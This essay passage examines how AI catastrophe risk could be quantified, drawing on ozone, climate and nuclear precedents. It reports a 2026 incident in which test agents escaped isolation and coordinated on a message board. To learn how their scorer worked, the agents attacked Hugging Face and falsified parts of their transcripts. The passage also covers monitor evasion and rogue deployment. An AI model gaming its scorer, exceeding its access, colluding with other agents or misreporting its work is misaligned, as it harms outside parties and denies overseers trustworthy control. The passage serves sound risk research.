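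Nobody has graded the parts of the story about misaligned goals. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong noted that test scores and revenue can be checked against reality but claims about alignment cannot, at least until something goes wrong. Accurate predictions about the pace of AI progress support the story's dates, but they are little evidence about whether Agent-4 would scheme.

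### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists, like the ozone groups, feed their scenarios into a model. The scenarios set out population, energy use and policy, and the model calculates the warming. *AI 2027* combines the outside conditions, the mechanisms and the outcome in one written scenario, so a reader who disagrees with the ending cannot tell whether the fault lies in the assumed conditions or the assumed mechanisms.

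Climate scientists have argued for more than 20 years about whether to assign probabilities even to their simpler kind of scenario. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published 40 emission scenarios without ranking them by likelihood. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers need probabilities to weigh a danger, and that if experts didn't supply them, users would make up their own with less knowledge. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that scientists can estimate the chances of many natural events from repeated observation, but not those of social developments. They feared that subjective probabilities would hide how little anyone knew.

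In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters reopened the debate over scenario probabilities by asking developers to state how likely each emissions scenario was. Researchers and journalists had often presented the highest-emission scenario as "business as usual", although falling prices for clean energy had made it increasingly unlikely. Other scientists defended continued use of that scenario because it closely matched total emissions up to 2020. In its 2021 report the IPCC still gave the scenarios no probabilities, but it mentioned that researchers considered the highest-emission ones unlikely because of recent developments in energy.

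The response to *AI 2027* supports Schneider's prediction about what users do. Many readers took the title as a forecast of the date, and in November 2025 the team added a note that they did not know when AI would reach human level. They explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were later. The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 in the story, but Lifland's median for it had been 2030. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that with unlimited time the team would have portrayed a spread of possible futures. That would have resembled the IPCC's approach and raised the same question of how to weight the futures.

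### Warning signs without probabilities

Many organisations write scenarios for purposes other than forecasting. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, calls its AI scenarios "not predictive" and uses them to show plausible paths and decision points. People can use such scenarios to plan their responses and choose what to watch for, even if nobody knows how likely the scenarios are.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote a loss-of-control playbook at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI. They placed 12 published scenarios on two scales, how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to stop, using economic damage as a stand-in. From these they derived three degrees of loss of control. A deviation is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and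 as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Their advice covers what the people deploying a system control: where they use it, what it can act on, and what they permit it to do. It does not depend on estimates of what AI systems can do or want. A company should ask whether an agent needs each tool, list everything the tool makes possible, and grant the fewest permissions the task allows. This advice is good whether the chance of a disaster is one in ten or one in 100,000.

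*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It separates indicators, which are behaviours that would signal danger, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong aim in a new situation), and drift in a model's behaviour over time.

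The indications then set a warning level. At level 1 they occur only in research or tests, and at level 2 sporadically in real use. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across several deployments. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, and also single cases with three or more indicators, strategic concealment or measurable harm. At level 5, human control mechanisms have failed and corrections no longer work. The institute also ran two exercises that simulated a loss of control, and found that policymakers knew little about what one could involve.

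A level can rise because the danger has grown or because people have looked harder. EleutherAI's evidence from improving audits has the same ambiguity. The levels are ordered, but they don't include rates of moving from one to another. Nobody knows how often or how quickly level 3 leads to level 5, because it has never happened.

Both works also rely on probabilities for key parts of their arguments. Stix and colleagues decline to estimate the risk but call it "highly unlikely" that society would never encounter a threat of losing control. If the chance of such a threat were a constant 0.5% a year, it would be almost certain to appear within a thousand years but would have only a 5% chance of appearing in the next ten. At 10% a year, the ten-year chance would be 65%. Their claim is consistent with both rates, which call for very different budgets. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that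 even a 5% chance of the worst case should compel decision-makers to act. To apply that rule, someone must judge whether the chance is above or below 5%.

The argument for numerical forecasts is strongest when a response is expensive. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a precaution would halve its probability. If the precaution costs $100 million, it is worth taking at any probability above 0.002%. If it costs $50 billion, perhaps because it delays a generation of models, the probability has to exceed 1%. A warning level can justify tighter permissions or another rehearsal without a forecast, but a government can't use it to decide whether to halt training at a cost of $50 billion, because that depends on whether the probability exceeds 1%.

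### From test results to a verdict

Developers already make decisions of this kind when they release a model. Some justify them with a risk report or with a more formal safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal literature review that miclchen wrote with the help of an AI model, sorts the arguments into three kinds. Inability arguments are that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried, control arguments are that safeguards would catch it, and alignment arguments are that it would not try.

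METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rests mostly on the model's lack of ability. METR put the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 40 minutes for a 50% success rate, far below what it thought a model would need to automate AI research or to survive on its own outside the company. METR measured the time horizon but had to judge the level needed, because no model has yet done either. The accuracy of that judgement matters little while models fall far short of the level, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, already had a time horizon of around 12 hours.

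Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 relies more on control. It examines nine pathways by which the model could contribute to a catastrophe, and argues that monitoring and other safeguards give meaningful but incomplete assurance for each. The evidence includes tests of whether the model can hide a second task from a monitor. After reviewing the pathways, the company's staff decide how large the remaining risk is.

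In the last step, reviewers turn the evidence into an overall judgement. They have test results from staged settings, a list of safeguards, and reasons to doubt both. They must allow for the possibility that the AI model recognised the tests, that the safeguards fail together, and that there is a tenth pathway beyond the nine considered. A model that combined the risk mechanisms would have a term for each of these possibilities. The reviewers instead discuss them and summarise the risk in a word or short phrase. In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". In September 2026 the company rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5 as "low".

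Readers can't tell from the words how far apart those two risks are. If "very low" meant at most one in 1,000 for each of nine pathways, the total could be as high as 0.9%. If it meant at most one in 100,000, the total could be no higher than 0.009%. Adding the pathways' probabilities gives a valid upper limit even if the pathways are related, so nine numbers would be enough to bound the risk from the listed pathways. American intelligence analysts had the same problem in 1951, when they called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw such estimates, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80%.

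Outside assessors also give verdicts in words. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and confidential information. METR studied the models' capabilities and alignment and the companies' monitoring. It concluded that agents working inside AI companies "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR has less reason than a developer to want a reassuring answer, but a reader cannot tell whether "plausibly" means 10% or 60%.

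In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases during training. This makes the last step harder, because reviewers have to judge a model that is still gaining abilities. If last month's tests showed that the model was unable to cause a catastrophe, an argument based on them might stop being valid before the training run ends.

Overall judgement, unlike the calculations described so far, can take account of evidence that fits into no formula. A reviewer who reads a transcript of an agent working around a blocked command learns something that a failure rate would not show. But nobody else can check how much weight the reviewer gave the transcript. Reviewers could reduce this problem by recording a probability for each pathway before they discuss the total, as SaferAI's experts did for each step of an attack.

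### What experts say when asked for a number

Surveys avoid vague words by asking for a probability. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were specialists in various risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions.

| By 2100 | Median AI specialist | Median superforecaster |
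|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.4% |

Under the 5% rule of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the specialists' figures would justify action if the worst case means a tenth of humanity dying, but not if it means extinction. The superforecasters' figures would not justify action in either case.

The participants spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but the gap between the groups hardly narrowed. The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After about two months of reading and discussion, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Both groups thought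 it very likely that AI would surpass people by 2100, so they disagreed mostly about what would follow.

The groups seem to have disagreed because they started from different views of how often the world changes drastically. If they had disagreed because each knew facts the other lacked, two months of discussion should have narrowed the gap much more. No laboratory result about language models is direct evidence of how often such changes happen.

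Large surveys do not solve the problem either. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The researchers made the same mistake as the forecasters of 1982, and any calculation that used an average of their answers would include that mistake.

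## How a model of an unprecedented catastrophe could be tested

Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way because no such catastrophe has happened. Jackson and colleagues call this a fundamental problem, because showing that a risk model is valid requires comparing it with the outcomes it was built to prevent.

Years without a catastrophe aren't strong evidence either. Suppose one model puts the chance at 1% a year and another at 0.01%. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of about 90% under the first model and 99.9% under the second, so someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right would still give the first a 47.5% chance. A useful test needs events that happen sooner or more often than the catastrophe.

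### The early test at 40 km

The ozone modellers had such a quantity in the ozone near 40 km. The 1985 models predicted that constant CFC emissions would eventually destroy 56 to 81% of the ozone at that height, but only 5 to 9% of total ozone. Chlorine destroys ozone quickly near 40 km because free oxygen atoms are plentiful there. Most ozone lies lower down, so the predicted change in the total was much smaller.

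The predictions for 40 km also depended less on how the levels of other gases would change. In the runs by Johnston and colleagues with 8 ppbv of chlorine and more methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide, two of the four models showed no loss of total ozone, yet ozone at 40 km still fell by 35 to 55%. Measurements at that height could therefore test the chlorine chemistry even if the change in total ozone remained uncertain.

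The full loss would take more than a century, so modellers needed a smaller prediction for years with existing measurements. In *Theory and Observations*, Isaksen, Eckman and colleagues used two-dimensional models to calculate the change in ozone from 1979 to 1985. The sun's ultraviolet output fell over the same years as part of its 11-year cycle, and such a fall also reduces ozone. The table compares the calculations with measurements by the SAGE satellite instruments and by the Umkehr method, which estimates ozone at different heights from the light of the twilight sky.

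| Source | Period | Change in ozone near 40 km |
|---|---|---|
| Models with CFCs, other gases and the weaker sun | 1979–1985 | −6 to −10% |
| One model with the weaker sun alone | 1979–1985 | −1.5 to −3% |
| SAGE satellites | 1979–1985 | −4 ± 4% |
| Umkehr stations | 1979–1986 | −9 ± 5% |

The satellite result fitted both calculations, so it could not show whether CFCs were responsible. The Umkehr result agreed better with the models that included CFCs. A third instrument showed a loss of about 20% at 50 km, but the assessors judged its data unfit for measuring such trends. Isaksen and colleagues concluded that the pattern of change with height was not distinctive enough to identify the cause.

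A longer record gave clearer evidence. The World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989) reports that, with the sun's effect removed, data from ten Umkehr stations showed an ozone loss of 4.8 ± 3.1% near 40 km between 1977 and 1987. The loss occurred where the theory had predicted, though it was somewhat smaller than the theory had implied.

The same assessment describes the models' failures elsewhere. Models with only gas reactions had not predicted the ozone loss that satellites showed near 25 km, which was about as large in percentage terms as the loss at 40 km. At middle and high northern latitudes, total ozone in winter had fallen two to three times as much as the models calculated. The models completely missed the Antarctic hole, which formed between about 12 and 24 km.

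The test at 40 km could succeed while the polar forecast failed because different reactions control ozone in the two places. At 40 km, ozone is controlled almost entirely by reactions between gases, which the models included. Over Antarctica, chlorine compounds also react on cloud particles, and the models left those reactions out. A correct result at 40 km was good evidence about the chlorine cycle but no evidence that the models included every important reaction. Measurements in the lower stratosphere, which holds most of the ozone, were a harder and more informative test.

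### Early tests for AI

Within months, auditors can check EleutherAI's prediction that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in old models. This check leaves the riskier part of the catastrophe model untested, which is whether misbehaviour passes from one AI system to the next. To test that, a developer could train two otherwise identical AI models, one on exercises written by AI agents and one on exercises written by people. The modellers would publish beforehand how much more they expect the first to misbehave.

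Jones and colleagues' forecasting method offers another early test. Before release, a developer could use it to predict the worst failure rate among the first million real queries, then compare the prediction with its logs a few weeks later. A large error would show that test queries differ from real ones, or that users had adapted to the model.

Modellers could also test the share of attempts that monitors miss, although nobody knows the total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, from two separate catches. If one monitor flags 60 attempts, another flags 50, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together the monitors found 80, so they missed about 20%. The method assumes that the monitors fail independently. If both overlook the same well-hidden attempts, the true total is higher, and modellers could not tell by comparing the lists.

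### Learning from near misses

Some accidents are preceded by many near misses. In 1978 the Lewis group, which reviewed the *Reactor Safety Study*, asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse potentially serious events at working reactors using the study's methods. The NRC set up a programme to do so in the summer of 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

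A precursor is an event that could have led to severe core damage if more equipment had failed or people had made further mistakes. Analysts match the failures that occurred with the accident sequences in a risk model, then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed (NRC, 1999). For example, emergency cooling in the invented reactor from the event-chain section fails if both pumps fail, each with a 3% chance, or if it loses power, with a 0.1% chance.

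Suppose a pipe leaks while one pump is broken. Cooling then depends on the other pump and the power supply, so the chance of a melted core is about 3.1%. If the pump is broken for a month but no pipe leaks, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the risk. The chance of a leak in that month is one in 12,000, and the broken pump raises the chance that cooling fails if a pipe leaks from 0.19% to 3.1%, so the added risk is about 2.4 in a million.

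NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) normally classes an event as a precursor at a probability of one in a million and as a significant precursor at one in 1,000. The month-long pump fault would meet the lower threshold, and the leak would meet both. Most event reports meet neither threshold. Analysts screened out 141 of the 165 reports in 2024 and examined the other 24, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

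These results can test a risk model before there are enough accidents to count. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* lists 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Of these, 262 had a chance of core melt above one in a million, 26 above one in 1,000 and three above one in ten. Using the lowest probability in each event's band gives at least 0.36 expected core melts. The *Reactor Safety Study*'s rate of one in 20,000 per reactor per year gives about 0.19 for a hundred reactors over those 37 years. The comparison is rough, because three events account for most of the 0.36 and the probabilities themselves come from risk models, but it suggests that the study's estimate was too low.

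The Three Mile Island accident supported the same conclusion. Even if a hundred reactors had run for four years between the study and the accident, the study's rate would have implied only a 2% chance of a melt. But one accident in 400 reactor-years is compatible with any true rate from about one in 16,000 to one in 70 per reactor per year, at the 95% confidence level. The accident was therefore better evidence for the study's ranking of dangers than for or against its total rate.

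In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and its operators noticed the valve in time, but the lesson did not reach those at Three Mile Island.

AI companies have no comparable programme. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst. A log would be a good start, but the 44 cases come without a count of the runs that produced them. Analysts also have no accepted set of accident sequences for AI, so they cannot yet calculate how close any of the 44 came to catastrophe.

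### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known AI near miss happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. It had also given many of them impossible tasks by mistake.

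Some agents looked for a way to cheat and found traces of other agents in a shared software store. One set up a message board there, and about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to generate the hidden codes, but believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One found working login details online, and others used a malicious dataset to run their own commands on the company's servers.

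The table sets the incident against the steps that would lead to a loss of control.

| Step | Evidence from the incident | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get dangerous access | Supposedly isolated agents reached one another and an outside company | How many agents in ordinary use could do the same |
| They make a serious attempt | About 700 joined, although they recognised that the attack was out of bounds | How often agents would do so when their tasks are possible |
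| The behaviour spreads | Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it | Whether they would recruit one another for a more harmful aim |
| Monitors miss it | The board ran for days, and agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined | The share of attempts that monitors miss |
| The harm becomes irreversible | None | Whether agents could resist a determined effort to stop them |

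The third row is probably the most useful to modellers. The formula for λ treats agent runs as independent, but here one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Leaving communication between agents out of a model of AI catastrophe may be an omission like the missing cloud reactions.

The incident can't be used to estimate the rate in the formula. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, 700 attackers would be 2.3% of them, but most of the 700 joined because they found the board, so their attacks were not independent. Counting the whole test as one trial leaves a single event, which is no better for estimating a rate than Three Mile Island was. The upper end of the 95% range is about 220 times the lower end. The test was also unusual because it involved impossible tasks, a highly persistent internal model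 and instructions to practise hacking.

The inquiry's three investigators had six days at OpenAI, did not examine the earlier incidents during training, and analysed only agents that used the board, so their data include none that failed to find it. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to read the records. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected one.

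*We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, later wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is an informed opinion about how close the incident came to a takeover, not a 50% chance that it would have become one. After a nuclear incident, an analyst could calculate such a chance from the safeguards that remained. For Hugging Face, an analyst would first have to list the remaining safeguards and estimate how often each fails against hundreds of cooperating agents.

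### Checking one number at a time

Experiments can test some of a model's inputs before any incident occurs. Suppose a cyber risk model assumes that AI raises a novice's chance of completing one step of an attack from 10% to 20%. A trial could randomly assign novice volunteers to attempt that step with or without the AI system. With 50 people in each group, random variation would often hide a real ten-point difference or produce a false one. With about 200 in each, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

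Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing such results with the model's estimate before putting them into the model, because otherwise researchers lose the chance to learn how good their estimates are. For ordinary crimes, researchers can also compare the model with past losses, although workshop participants warned that sources differ widely on how much damage those crimes caused.

Correcting one input can make a model's total less accurate. If a model overestimates the number of attackers threefold and underestimates the damage per attack threefold, the errors cancel and its estimate of expected harm is correct. A trial that corrected only the number of attackers would reduce that estimate to a third of its true value. Partial tests are therefore more reliable for improving a model's parts than for judging its total.

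Sensitivity analysis shows which parts of the model deserve the effort by varying each input across its plausible range and recording how far the result moves. When several inputs change together, Shapley values divide the total change between them by averaging each input's effect over every order in which they could change. Suppose λ is 0.001 a year, and then agent runs rise tenfold while the share of attempts that monitors miss doubles, so λ rises to 0.02. The increase in runs adds 0.009 if it comes first and 0.018 if it comes second. The average is 0.0135, so the runs account for 71% of the increase in λ and the monitors' higher miss rate accounts for 29%.

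Workshop participants also suggested checking whether this ranking stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. A stable ranking would show that the model is consistent, but it could still be wrong. Sensitivity analysis can reveal a problem that no trial will fix soon, as it did with the self-reproduction rate in EleutherAI's model.

### When several models agree

According to Jackson and colleagues, workshop participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models. One reason is that different decisions need different models. A regulator setting a safety limit may want a cautious upper estimate, while a company choosing between precautions may only need to rank them correctly. Comparing models can also show how much the answer depends on their structure, since their disagreements help identify the assumptions that matter.

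Bayesian model averaging combines them into one forecast:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \sum_i w_i P_i$$

Here *P<sub>i</sub>* is the probability from model *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is its weight, which grows when the model predicts observations well. Suppose one model gives 1%, another gives 30%, and they start with equal weights. Their weighted average is 15.5%. If later measurements of how many attempts monitors catch are twice as likely under the first model as under the second, the weights become two-thirds and one-third, and the average falls to 10.7%.

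The new weights are only as relevant as the measurements used to set them. If the models disagree mainly about whether an undetected attempt becomes irreversible, their records of predicting monitoring results are little help in choosing between them. Similarly, ozone measurements at an altitude of 40 km would have been a poor way to choose between two forecasts for Antarctica.

Averaging models also cannot correct an error they all share. In 1985, four ozone models with fixed temperatures gave losses of 62 to 64% at 40 km for constant CFC emissions, but all four lacked the cloud reactions. Johnston and colleagues wrote that year that one might reasonably hope that the omission of critical steps was "now less likely".

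Modellers can reduce this danger by giving groups different starting points. They can also ask each group to list the effects it has seen but left out, as the 1985 panel did with the crucial surface reaction. For AI, such a list would now include recruitment between agents. An outside group could then add each omitted effect at a plausible strength and see whether the forecast changes.

### Predictions with dates

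Modellers can adjust a model after the fact to fit almost anything, so a real test requires publishing the predictions first. Here is an invented example:

*In the 90 days after release, version 3 of the company's monitor will flag between 20 and 60 attempts to disable logging per million agent runs. Probability: 80%. This assumes that agents get no new permissions. If the rate in pre-release tests carried over unchanged, the figure would be 5.*

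The prediction specifies the behaviour, the instrument, the period and the number of runs to divide by. It also fixes the version of the monitor, because a better one would find more attempts even if the agents had not changed. The last sentence gives a rival prediction because a result could otherwise fit the model and its competitor equally well, as the first satellite measurements of ozone did.

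The condition about permissions makes it possible to distinguish errors in the model from changes outside it. Isaksen and colleagues had the same problem predicting ozone for 1985 to 1990, when both chlorine and the sun's ultraviolet output would rise. They calculated that total ozone would increase by about 1.5% if the solar cycle was strong and 0.3% if it was weak. Someone who knew only that CFCs destroy ozone might have mistaken either increase for a refutation. AI modellers should publish results for several levels of agent use, or rerun the unchanged model once they know the actual level.

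A single prediction is a weak test of a model, so a modeller should publish many. If a modeller publishes 50 separate 80% ranges, about 40 should contain the actual result. If only 25 did, that would show the ranges were much too narrow. The modeller must also publish the scoring rule at the start, because the way predictions are averaged can change the grade substantially, as it did when the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*.

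The modellers should also publish the assumptions behind each input, the evidence for them and how confident they are. Workshop participants wanted updates whenever an important assumption fails, a much more capable model appears or someone documents a new kind of attack, as well as on a fixed schedule. Earlier versions should stay public so that readers can still see failed predictions. Some details of misuse models could help attackers, so participants suggested giving these only to trusted technical bodies. They also thought no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it.

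Finally, the set should list the inputs that none of its predictions test. In the formula for λ, these include the chance that an undetected attempt becomes irreversible, so a model could predict agent use, attempts and detection perfectly for years and still be far wrong about the risk of catastrophe.
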